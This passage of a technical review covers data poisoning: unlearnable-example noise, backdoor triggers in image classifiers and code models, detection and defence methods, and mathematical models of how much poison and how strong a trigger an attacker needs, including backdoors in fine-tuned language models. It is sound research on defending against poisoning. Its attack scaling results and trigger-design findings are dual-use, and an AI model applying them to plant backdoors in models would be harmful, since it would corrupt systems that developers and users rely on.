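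The patterns also differed in other ways. The block patterns were identical for every image in a class and slightly visible, while most of the optimised ones were different for each image and harder to see. Comparing only block patterns removes some of these differences, but peak accuracy still varied widely, at 24.51% with four blocks and 66.58% with 1,024. (It was 75.83% with a single block, but that pattern had only eight possible colours for ten classes, so some classes must have shared one.) Learning speed doesn't fully explain this variation. Networks generally learned patterns with more blocks faster, but four and 16 blocks did the most damage.

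Error-maximising noise starts as a way of fooling trained models, but its ability to fool them does not explain well how effective it is as poison. One version fooled four trained networks on 91% of images on average, but a network trained on those images still reached 80% accuracy. Noise can evidently mislead a finished model without being easy for a new one to learn.

### Removing the shortcut

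These patterns work by offering a shortcut, so a developer can try to keep the network from learning it. Yu and colleagues took a network already trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Accuracy was between 87.6% and 95.2% for the five kinds of pattern they tested, compared with 95.4% for clean data. The frozen network had learned to detect features of real photographs, and its output apparently contained little of the pattern. When Yu and colleagues instead retrained all the layers, the network learned the shortcut and accuracy fell to between 15.7% and 39.5%.

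More recent work suggests that retraining every layer can be much safer than that. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 54.20% accuracy when every layer was retrained on data with Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns. The same kind of network reached 13.54% when trained from scratch on that data, and a pretrained one reached 84.10% when retrained on clean data. With error-minimising noise, the pretrained network reached 61.82%. The noise did more damage as more of the pretrained layers were replaced with random ones, so pretraining was probably protecting the network.

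The two groups' results may differ because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Yu and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher, which could have overwritten most of the earlier learning. But they also used a different network and kind of pretraining, so the cause isn't certain.

Li and colleagues also designed patterns to defeat pretrained networks. Their method tests each pattern on pictures from other classes and adjusts it until it influences the network more than the picture does. This reduced a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. Image compression restored accuracy to 68.08%, but only when it was heavy enough to visibly damage the pictures. Pretraining therefore protects well against older patterns but poorly against those designed to defeat it.

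Other countermeasures also work only against particular patterns. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.02% on data with error-minimising noise, but accuracy on data with a one-pixel pattern was only 11.08%. Randomly distorting the training images and masking parts of them worked better against the single pixel (79.70%) than against the noise (36.26%). Neither countermeasure raised accuracy above 34% when the images contained both patterns. These results are a problem for the prediction that reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts makes poisoning harder in general.

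Dang, Sura and Xiong (October 2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, trained a network on the protected images until it depended on the pattern, then searched for the combination of distortions, such as blurring, shearing and colour changes, that most increased its errors. Those distortions presumably destroy the pattern. A new network trained on images distorted this way reached 80.0% accuracy on clean images when the pattern was error-minimising noise and 85.88% when it was NTGA. The distortions found on error-minimising noise didn't transfer well. For two other kinds of pattern, randomly chosen distortions worked better.

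Developers can also use a generative model to redraw each picture without the pattern. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes this method as restoring the data well but requiring extra data and complex models that are hard to use at large scale.

New patterns also keep appearing, and some take little computation to make. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) generates them using only linear classifiers. But the timing favours the developer. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues pointed out in 2023, nobody can change a photograph after publishing it, so its pattern has to withstand every countermeasure invented later. A cautious photographer might therefore decide not to rely on such a pattern for pictures that will still be online in ten years.

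### How much of the data, and how much of the concept

In nearly all these experiments, every training image contained the pattern, so for CIFAR-10 the poison count was 50,000 and the poison share was 100%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to use these methods in practice, partly because the methods require altering a large portion of the training set, for example more than half. Clean images are the most direct kind of competing clean data, because they lack the pattern and a network must learn something about their content to classify them.

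Unlearnable examples can do harm even when mixed with clean data. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on a clean half of the data reached 91.16% accuracy, and adding unlearnable examples to that half reduced it to 69.68%. This is worse than the usual expectation that the altered images would merely be useless. The experiment still used far more poisoned data than the few hundred documents that can plant a backdoor in a language model.

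The aim also differs from redefinition, since these patterns make a network fail at everything. Some experiments came closer to a targeted attack by adding the patterns to particular people's photographs in a face-recognition dataset, which lowered accuracy on those people. But if every photograph of a person carries the pattern, the network has no clean photographs to learn the face from, so the attacker has no existing concept to overcome.

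Of these patterns, error-maximising noise comes closest to redefining a concept. The network trained on it scored 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so it had probably learned to connect real features of the pictures with the wrong classes. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network trained on such noise, using 5,000 clean images, accuracy rose to 69.99%. The same procedure gave 35.97% on a network with random parameters. It gave at most 34.09% for error-minimising noise applied identically across each class, so that network had learned almost nothing useful about the pictures. Patterns that seem equally destructive when judged by a network's answers can therefore differ greatly in how much of the concept the network still learns.

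## Image classifiers: a planted trigger as one more strong feature

An attacker who plants a backdoor in an image classifier adds a trigger pattern to far fewer images than it takes to spoil a whole dataset, which requires patterns in most of the images. The attacker usually relabels the altered images as a chosen class, though some attacks keep the labels correct and add the trigger only to images already in that class. Either way, the network has to learn the trigger from a few examples while the rest of the data teach it to classify images by their content.

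### How few examples are enough

A single training photograph can affect a classifier's predictions for other pictures. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a training set that contained a picture of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, against a pink background. The trained classifier gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background.

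To study such cases systematically, the researchers added a pattern to a few images of one class in each of three standard collections of 50,000 or 60,000 small images, leaving the labels correct. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest pattern, random noise spread over the whole image, marking only three training images (about 0.005% of the data) was enough to raise the count significantly in all three collections and for both reported classes.

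A rise of 0.1 in probability often won't change the network's answer. Accuracy on marked test images began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images, while accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed. So a few marked images can teach a network a weak association, but it takes more to make the trigger reliably change its answers.

Yang and colleagues compared seven patterns, from a tiny mark to noise across the picture, and planted the same numbers of each. Patterns that changed the pixels more had a stronger effect, with a correlation between 0.84 and 0.98 depending on the dataset. This is the closest experiment so far to a fair test of the prediction that poison needs fewer examples when its pattern is more available, because the patterns differed mainly in how easily a network could detect them. They matched in count and in predictivity, since each appeared only on images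 of one class. However, large patterns also lowered the accuracy of networks that had never seen them in training, so part of the correlation may arise because the patterns disrupt classification rather than because networks learn them.

They also tested ordinary scenery, using photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings such as autumn, grass and water. They removed every training photograph with a given setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. For example, the only autumn photographs might show aeroplanes. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs significantly changed how often the network gave the label for that kind of object to other objects in the same setting.

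This comes closer to redefinition than a backdoor does, because the test photographs were unaltered. But the researchers had removed every other autumn picture, so there was no clean data about autumn to compete with the planted pictures. A model trained on photographs from the web will have seen thousands of autumn scenes without aeroplanes, and the experiment doesn't show how many planted pictures would outweigh them.

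Even a trigger can need more than a few poisoned examples, and the number depends heavily on the model and how it was trained. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, report attacks on three image transformers that were trained on clean data and then trained further on partly poisoned data. When 1% of the images carried the trigger, it worked 97% of the time on the largest model and less than 0.2% of the time on the two smaller ones. At 10%, it worked at least 97% of the time on all three.

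Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear model, in which the pattern's effect rises steeply as soon as any examples contain it, provided the pattern is large compared with the random variation in the same part of the input. Their analysis suggested two countermeasures, adding random noise to the training images and penalising large parameters. At the right strength, both weakened the association with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed it. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples were ineffective.

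### Triggers that nobody planted

The pink background became a trigger by accident, which suggests that triggers and ordinary features may be the same kind of thing. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) makes this argument with three examples.

In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. A classifier trained on the modified dataset tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when they added a hat. The poisoned pictures were fairly realistic, and hats already appeared in the dataset, though rarely.

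The other two examples involve no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a classifier trained on the original ImageNet likely to answer "tennis ball". Adding antlers to pictures from other classes in CIFAR-10 makes a classifier more likely to answer "deer". The antlers are the better example because adding them to a car doesn't make it a deer, whereas a picture with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball.

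The hats also blur the distinction between an added association and redefinition, because people wear hats in ordinary photographs. A model that has learned to treat hats as evidence of cats could misclassify those photographs without further action by the attacker.

Natural backdoors are features that act as triggers in a normally trained model. Researchers have recently found them in models that process computer code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 44 combinations of model, task and target output, using only models trained on data with no planted examples. They used a search procedure designed for recovering planted triggers to find variable and function names that would change a model's output. Renaming a variable shouldn't affect that output, since it doesn't change what the program does.

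The names they found changed the answers of models that detect defective code in 3% to 74% of cases. When the model writes a summary or a repair, the success rate was about 1% to 22%. In one test of code search, replacing a variable's name with a common word moved an insecure piece of code from sixth place in the results to second. Planted triggers were much stronger, with success rates close to 100% on the same kinds of defect detector. These detectors were only 60% to 66% accurate on a yes-or-no question, so their answers may have been easy to change.

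Chen and colleagues attribute natural backdoors to shortcut learning. In the code-search and summarisation tasks, each name they analysed contained at least one word that appeared unusually often with the target output in the training data. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing other words. Changing seven training settings, such as the learning rate, made little difference, which also suggests the data were responsible.

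However, the most strongly associated words worked only slightly better than random words when used without the rest of the name. The search had optimised whole combinations of words against the model, so some of their effect may come from how easily optimised inputs fool neural networks in general, rather than from a shortcut in the data. The models were also small or old by current standards. The only large commercial one was GPT-3.5, where one of the three triggers tried worked 12% of the time and the other two failed.

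### Why a detector needs an assumption

If an unaltered dataset can contain features that work as triggers, a defender can't identify poison just by looking for such features. Suppose two developers have identical collections of photographs in which some of the cats wear hats. An attacker added the hats to one collection, while the cats in the other were dressed up by their owners. A program that sees only the photographs and labels can't determine which collection was poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They found that existing defences rely on such assumptions, often without stating them.

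| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the network's internal activity | The attacker designs the poison to avoid this separation |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small mark | The trigger is something like a hat |
| Learning from poisoned images doesn't help the network classify clean ones | The poisoned images have correct labels |
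| Features that appear in many images are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy also depends on rare features |

The conclusion applies only to what a defender can learn from the dataset, so other information, such as a record of who supplied each picture, may still help. Planted and natural triggers may also still usually look different. In the code models, inputs with a planted trigger formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while inputs with a natural trigger remained mixed with ordinary ones. In the last layer, planted triggers shifted the model's internal activity by 7.8 units on average, compared with 2.8 for natural ones. A defender may therefore catch many careless attackers with a method that would fail against a careful one.

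### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They treat a feature as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears or a particular mark. They define its strength by how a model's output would change if the training set contained one more example with that property.

The output they use is the margin, which is the classifier's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. For a poisoned image, the label is the one the attacker chose, so a large margin means that the attack is working. The output function of a feature is

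g(k) = E[ f(z; S′) ], given that S′ contains exactly k examples with the feature

Here S′ is a random subset of the training data, z is an image that has the feature but isn't in S′, and f(z; S′) is the margin on z of a model trained on S′. E means the average over many such images and subsets. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average margin is 2.00 when 250 training images carry a mark and 2.03 when 251 do, the strength of the mark at k = 250 is 0.03.

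To measure this, the researchers put a small square on a random 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and relabelled those images as one class. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and grouped the networks by how many marked images each had seen. The margin on marked images rose steadily with that number, so the mark had positive strength. The margin on unmarked images didn't visibly change.

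This experiment provides little evidence about how few marked images are enough. One per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 images, so a random half of the set contains about 250 marked images, and rarely fewer than 220 or more than 280. The results from the 100,000 networks therefore show the slope of g only in that narrow range. They provide almost no evidence about the first few dozen examples, where Yang and colleagues saw networks begin to learn a pattern.

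A feature's strength is also different from its availability. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one more photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while one more photograph of sky or grass makes little difference. Grass is easy to detect, but unlike a new mark, it already appears in many clean images, which compete with the poisoned ones. A trigger could be strong because it is easy to detect, because it predicts the label perfectly or because the clean data contain nothing about it. The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

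### Finding the strongest feature

A defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so the detector has to find a strong feature without labels showing which images contain it. The detector works in four steps.

1. Train 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data.
2. For each image, estimate how much including each of the other images in training raises its margin.
3. Search for groups of images that raise one another's margins the most. Images with the same trigger should form such a group, because each one teaches the network to give the attacker's label to the others.
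4. Remove the images that appear most often in these groups, usually a tenth of the data, and train a new network on the rest.

Khaddaj and colleagues proved that an exact search would find all the poisoned images and no others if the estimates were accurate and the trigger were stronger, by a wide enough margin, than any other equally common feature. An exact search would take too long, so they used an approximate one that starts from many random groups.

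They tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 15.7% to 99.2%. With the detector, it ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned images don't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better on six of the attacks. On the other two, which kept the labels correct, it left success rates of 9.9% and 26.1%, so the new assumption is useful mainly when the older one fails.

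The new assumption failed at first for an attack with a trigger on 5% of the images. The researchers knew which images they had poisoned, so they checked whether the trigger's estimated strength could separate those images from clean ones. The AUC was at least 0.97 in seven of the eight attacks, but 0.61 in this one, where guessing would give 0.5. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough that one more no longer raised the margin. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, even though the trigger still worked very well.

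This exposes a gap in their justification for the assumption. An effective trigger must have a low g(0) and a high g(k) once all the poison is present, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between. But the detector measures the slope at only one point, which may lie beyond the steep part. When the researchers trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of half, which reduced the average number of poisoned images to about 750, the AUC rose to 0.993. A defender in practice wouldn't know which subset size to use and might have to repeat the procedure at several sizes.

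The detector also removes a fixed share of the data whether or not anyone has poisoned it. In a clean dataset, it would presumably discard examples of the strongest natural features, possibly including images of rare dog breeds. It also takes too much computation to use on large modern models. Training 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors, because each network was small and needed only about 40 seconds.

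### Using a shallow branch to catch the trigger

These experiments show that triggers behave like strong features, but not that networks learn them because they are easy. One way to test whether ease is the reason is to train a shallow network alongside a deep one. If triggers are easier to learn than the content of pictures, the shallow network should learn the triggers first, since it has less capacity to learn anything complicated.

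Zhu and colleagues ran this test as the basis for a defence. They took a 16-layer image classifier and added a two-layer branch that led directly from the image to the final classification step. The model's prediction was the average of the two branches' predictions. They then trained the model on CIFAR-10 with five attacks.

In the first few epochs, the shallow branch responded to the trigger more often than the deep branch and was worse at classifying clean images. After one epoch of training with a simple trigger, the shallow branch represented most of the poisoned images as a tight cluster, while the deep branch scattered them, often near other images of their true classes.

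The researchers also measured the training signal that each branch received from its errors. Before training, the two signals were about equal for both poisoned and clean images. Within six epochs, the shallow branch's signal from poisoned images had grown to more than 20 times the deep branch's when the trigger was a simple mark, and to more than 1,000 times for some other triggers. For clean images, the two signals stayed about equal.

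This supports the idea that the trigger is an easy feature, because both branches saw the same images with the same labels and differed only in their design. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the shallow branch also had an attention layer, which emphasises the most informative parts of an image and was included to help the branch find triggers.

Zhu and colleagues note that without intervention the deep branch eventually learns the trigger as well. When they left out the extra training terms described below, the final network still had an attack success rate between 77% and 99.9%, depending on the attack. Ease of learning therefore explains only which branch learns the trigger first.

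Their defence, called Trapping and Removing, prolongs the early separation. After the first epoch, it adds terms to the training objective. Some push the two branches towards different internal representations and predictions, while others keep the shallow branch on its earlier course and steer the deep branch away from it. For each image, the model gives more weight to whichever branch is less certain, which lets the deep branch learn the easy clean images that the shallow one learned first. The developer deletes the shallow branch after training.

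The defence reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.5% to 93.4%. It needs no clean reference data and took about 27% longer than normal training in a test with the 16-layer network, which makes it far more practical than training 100,000 networks.

Changing the shallow branch further tested the explanation. The table shows the attack success rate after the defence for the 16-layer network on CIFAR-10.

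| Trigger | One-layer branch (%) | Two-layer branch (%) | Three-layer branch (%) | Two layers, no attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed mark | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pattern blended into the image | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Slight warping of the image | 81.71 | 1.33 | 80.41 | 81.41 |
| Different mark on each image | 86.34 | 1.06 | 65.16 | 88.08 |

Every version of the branch caught the simple triggers, even without the attention layer. Only one version caught the two complex triggers, as expected if the branch works by absorbing easy features. But the two complex attacks also include some correctly labeled images that carry a trigger, so the trigger is less predictive as well as more complex. In at least one case, the three-layer branch also failed for a separate reason. It learned the per-image marks quickly, but its predictions were so confident that the weighting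 rule passed most of the poisoned images to the deep branch.

Complex triggers can also work. With 10% of the images poisoned and no defence, the warping trigger succeeded 92% of the time and the per-image marks 85%, compared with 99.9% for the simple mark. We can't tell from a single poisoning rate how many more poisoned images the complex triggers would need to match the simple mark.

All of these attacks add something to the image that a shallow branch could learn to recognise. The defence may offer little protection against an attack that redefines a concept without such an addition, for example by labelling unaltered photographs of cows as "horse".

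An attacker who knows about the shallow branch might design a trigger that this branch learns slowly. Zhu and colleagues tried this by optimising a trigger on their own copy of the two-branch model, where it eventually worked 99.8% of the time on the deep branch and 55.6% on the shallow one. They then trained a new model with the defence. Its shallow branch again learned the trigger first, even though the trigger had been hard for the original shallow branch to learn, and the final success rate was 0.01%.

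## How much poison is needed: solvable models

Most of the experiments on triggers tested only one or two poisoning rates, so they don't show how much more poison an attacker would need if the developer collected ten times as much clean data, or how much less if the trigger were twice as strong. With simplified mathematical models, researchers can calculate such quantities exactly, though only for the learners those models describe.

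### Counting the examples on each side

The simplest model is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that n clean examples and m poisoned ones all contain the same cue, the look of a cow. The clean ones have the label "cow", the poisoned ones have the label "horse", and nothing else distinguishes them. The model must then give all of them the same probability p of being a horse. Standard training minimises the log loss, which in this case is

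loss = −m log p − n log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when

p = m / (m + n)

The best fit therefore matches the proportions of the labels. With n = 5,000 clean cows and m = 500 poisoned ones, the probability p of "horse" is about 9%, and the model still answers "cow". It switches to "horse" only when m exceeds n, and p reaches 90% when m is nine times n. If the developer doubles the number of clean cows, the attacker has to double the poison to get the same effect.

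If the poisoned pictures have a cue of their own, such as a small mark that appears in no clean picture, the model can give marked and unmarked cows different probabilities. All m marked cows have the label "horse", so the best fit for them is p = 1, however many unmarked cows there are.

A real network won't learn a firm rule from one marked picture, because each training step changes it only slightly. A crude way to include this resistance is to add k imaginary marked pictures with the label "cow":

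p = m / (m + k)

If k is 30, p reaches 90% with 270 poisoned pictures, whether the collection contains ten thousand clean pictures or ten million.

To redefine a concept, an attacker has to outnumber the clean examples of it, which fits the roughly linear relation between clean data and required poison in the Nightshade experiments. A backdoor instead adds an association with a cue that the clean data don't contradict, which fits the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

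An attacker can also reduce n by choosing a narrower target. A collection with 5,000 pictures of cows might include only 50 on beaches, so slightly more than 50 poisoned pictures could be enough to change the model's answer for cows on beaches. But this works only if the model treats those pictures as a separate group, in which case it would still label the other 4,950 as cows.

Experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, support the prediction for backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a small language model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common at about 1,000. Success therefore depended on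 the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the experiment can't show whether the same number would be enough among a million clean examples.

Clean data can even help the attacker, which the counting model doesn't predict. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the user had a particular name. The backdoor never worked without clean examples, but when 100,000 were added, it worked 72.0% of the time and the model never answered in German for other names. The extra training steps didn't explain the increase. The clean examples, which had other names or none, may have helped the model learn that the name was what mattered. Diluting a suspicious dataset with clean data may therefore make a backdoor stronger.

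### Why a few poisoned examples have a large early effect

The counting model describes the end of training. Early in training, a small amount of poison can have much more influence than its numbers suggest, because examples that a model already fits well have little effect on it. With the log loss, each example pushes the model's score towards its own label by

push = 1 − (probability the model gives to that label)

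Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 99.9% on each of 10,000 clean cow pictures. Each picture pushes by 0.001, for a total of 10 units. Now add 100 similar pictures labeled "horse". The model gives that label a probability of 0.1%, so each one pushes by 0.999, for a total of about 100 units. The poison is about 1% of the data, but it pushes ten times as hard as all the clean pictures combined.

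If the poisoned pictures have no cue of their own, this advantage soon fades, as the table shows.

| Probability of "horse" for every cow (%) | Push from 10,000 clean pictures | Push from 100 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 50 |

As "horse" becomes more probable, the model fits the clean pictures less well, and they push harder towards "cow". The two pushes balance when the probability of "horse" is 100 / 10,100, or 0.99%, as in the counting model. If the poisoned pictures carry a mark, their push can change parameters that respond only to the mark. Clean pictures don't affect those parameters, so the push continues until the model fits the poison. A large network might also memorise the 100 poisoned pictures one by one, which would fit their labels without changing the answer for any other cow.

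Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied a similar imbalance in small transformers. Once a shortcut handles most of the examples, those examples have little further effect on training and the exceptions dominate, an effect they call shortcut saturation. The networks had to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number, and they varied how often this gave the right answer in training. They counted a run as successful if the network at some point correctly answered all 2,048 test examples on which the shortcut failed.

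In transformers with two layers and two attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions), no run succeeded when the shortcut was right half the time, which is no better than chance. When it was right 90% of the time, 77% of runs succeeded. In the simplest one-layer networks, success fell from 33% of runs to none with the same increase in the shortcut's accuracy.

The counting model helps explain the one-layer result. A network that uses only the shortcut does best by giving its answer a probability of 90%. Each exception then pushes the parameters nine times as hard as each ordinary example (0.9 against 0.1), but there are only a ninth as many exceptions, so the total pushes cancel. The simplest one-layer networks ended training close to this balance, with a ratio of 8.8 and the two groups pushing in almost exactly opposite directions. The average ratio was higher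 in the two-layer networks (16.8 or 26.7, depending on the number of heads), many of which learned to use the sum.

Chou and Hoang did not study poisoning, so applying their result to it is an inference. The well-fitted clean data would correspond to the majority and the poison to the exceptions. The two-layer networks could avoid the balance because one rule, the sum, fitted both groups. If the poison has a mark, a rule such as "cow, unless there is a mark" also fits both groups. If the poison is ordinary cows with the wrong label, no general rule does. A network that quickly fits its clean data might therefore learn a backdoor sooner, but the result gives no reason to expect that a little poison could redefine a concept.

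Even the inference about backdoors is tentative. The exceptions made up 10% of the data, far more than most attackers could plant, and the evidence for the mechanism is correlational. The benefit of a second layer also reversed on one of the four main tasks.

### Trading trigger strength for poison

In the counting model, a cue is either present or absent, so the model can't show whether a stronger trigger needs fewer examples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a model in which trigger strength varies continuously.

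Seddik and Seddik's data form two clusters, one for each class, centred at μ and −μ with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The attacker takes a fraction π of the first class, moves each of those points a distance α (the trigger strength) in a direction v, and gives them the second class's label. The moved points form a third cluster. To measure the attack success rate, Seddik and Seddik apply the same shift to new points from the first class.

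The classifier is a single "quadratic neuron":

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) determines the label. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier, and the second is the square of how far a point lies along a direction u, weighted by β. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear version, in which β is zero, with a feature-learning version, in which u points along the trigger (after an adjustment for noise) and β is learned during training. Fixing u in advance is a simplification. When they trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger was 64% to 95% of the maximum possible.

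In the linear version, poison affects the classifier in two steps.

1. The poisoned points give the classifier a weight along the trigger direction. This weight is proportional to πα, because it grows with both the number of poisoned points and the distance the attacker moved them.
2. A new point with the trigger has also moved by α, so its score changes by the weight times α, which is proportional to πα².

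In the feature-learning version, β is proportional to πα² when there is little poison. The quadratic term multiplies β by the square of the shift, so the score changes in proportion to πα⁴. To keep the success rate constant, an attacker with less poison therefore needs a trigger of strength

- α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning
- α ∝ π^(−1/4) with feature learning

Doubling the strength of the trigger reduces the poison an attacker needs to a quarter in the linear version and to a sixteenth in the feature-learning version.

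This is an exact form of the prediction that more available features need fewer poisoned examples, because α plays the same role as amplification in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The linear rule also matches the trade-off that Lim and colleagues' analysis of learning speed implies. Feature learning makes the trade-off much better for the attacker.

The required trigger strength can still be large in absolute terms. Suppose a classifier has 93% accuracy on clean data, and an attacker poisons 0.01% of one class and wants the trigger to work 90% of the time. By Seddik and Seddik's formulas, the shift has to be about 250 times the noise in the trigger direction without feature learning, and about 19 times with it. Neither attack would be obvious from the classifier's accuracy on clean data, because that accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

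The feature-learning rule also applies when u is only partly aligned with the trigger. The quadratic term matters more than the linear one once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, so less alignment is needed when the poison is rarer. If the attacker poisons 0.01% of the class, the threshold is roughly 10% of the maximum overlap.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant in language models, but it doesn't fully explain this. If the trigger's strength is fixed, keeping πα⁴ constant means keeping the poisoned fraction π constant, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow with the dataset. If the clean data grew twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the trigger would have to be about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times in the linear version, so feature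 learning reduces the effect of clean data but doesn't remove it.

The reason is that every clean point has some random displacement along the trigger direction. A classifier that responds to this direction makes extra errors on clean points, so training on clean data reduces that response. But a phrase that appears in no clean document doesn't vary at all in the clean data, so the counting model is probably a better guide for that kind of trigger.

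Seddik and Seddik tested the rules on pairs of classes from three image collections, covering handwritten digits, clothing, and CIFAR-10's ships and birds. For each pair, they drew 10,000 artificial points from bell curves with the same average and spread as the images. The required strengths closely followed the two rules. When they poisoned 1% of one class with a trigger of strength 1, the success rate with feature learning was 97% for digits, 95% for clothing and 53% for CIFAR-10, compared with 15%, 7% and 33% for the linear version.

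These tests support the mathematics more than its application to photographs, because the data were Gaussian by construction. The theory predicts equal accuracy on clean data, but the feature-learning version was more accurate (97% against 85% for digits), so something other than the trigger may have contributed to the gap. The poisoned shares ranged from 1% to 36%, far higher than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network with and without feature learning, and with feature learning a weaker trigger was enough at every share they tested.

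### When a stronger trigger works less well

In that model, the attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and in use, which isn't always possible. Someone who wants to fool a car with a sticker on a road sign can make the sticker as bright as they like in the poisoned photographs, but not on the street. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed the trigger's strength in use and varied only its strength in training, α. They found that the attack works best at an intermediate α.

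The reason is that a strong trigger makes the poisoned examples too easy. If the trigger is very weak in training, the classifier barely learns it. If it is very strong, a small weight on the trigger is enough to fit every poisoned example, and the same small weight then has little effect on an input with a weaker trigger. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, the weight is approximately

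h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

A, B and C depend on the data and the amount of poison, but not on α. If all three equal 1, the weight is 0.40 at α = 0.5, peaks at 0.50 when α = 1, and falls to 0.24 at α = 4.

Flynn and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, with a four-pixel patch in one corner as the trigger and 5% of the data poisoned. As they made the patch stronger in training, the attack success rate rose and then fell, for both a linear classifier and a ResNet-18. They ran each experiment 25 times, so the decline is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The decline limits the prediction about availability, because it shows that making a planted feature easier to learn helps the attacker only up to a point, unless the feature is equally strong when someone uses the model.

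Their theory also covers a trigger of zero strength, where the poison is only ordinary examples with wrong labels. This is the closest their model comes to redefinition. In the squared-error version, the classifier's weight on the real difference between the classes is then proportional to 1 − 2φ, where φ is the poison share. Each mislabelled example cancels one correct example, much as in the counting model, so mislabelling 5% of the data removes only 10% of the weight.

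As the trigger gets stronger, the weight on the real difference recovers. For a broad class of loss functions, and with plenty of data, the classifier approaches the one that training on the clean examples alone would produce. Accuracy on clean images also rose with trigger strength in the ResNet-18 experiment. A strong trigger therefore separates the poison from the concept, which helps the attacker avoid detection but makes the poison less likely to redefine the concept.

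### Which patterns are cheapest to plant

An attacker also has to choose the trigger's direction, meaning which combination of pixels or other inputs to change. In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, the required strength is proportional to 1/T, where

T = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Σ describes how much the data vary in each direction. If v is one of the data's principal directions, with standard deviation σ, then T = 1/σ. A direction with σ = 0.5 has T = 2, and one with σ = 2 has T = 0.5, so the second needs a trigger four times as strong. T is therefore largest, and the attack needs the weakest trigger, in the direction where clean data vary least.

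According to Seddik and Seddik's formula, a trigger needs the most poison in the direction where the data vary most. They mistakenly conclude that it needs less poison in directions where the data already vary, because they describe T as large there. They also chose the direction of greatest variation for their image tests. Their misinterpretation of the formula doesn't affect the exponents −1/2 and −1/4.

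Other theoretical work agrees with the formula. Flynn and colleagues proved for squared error that the most damaging trigger direction is the one along which the clean data vary least. They also tried 20 directions as triggers for a ResNet-18, and those with less variation worked better. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, had already shown this for Gaussian data and a fixed poison share. They also proved that if the clean data don't vary at all along some direction, an arbitrarily weak trigger there can succeed given enough data. This may explain why triggers too faint for people to see can work, since photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Wang and colleagues didn't settle what happens as the poison share approaches zero, the case that matters most for web-scale data.

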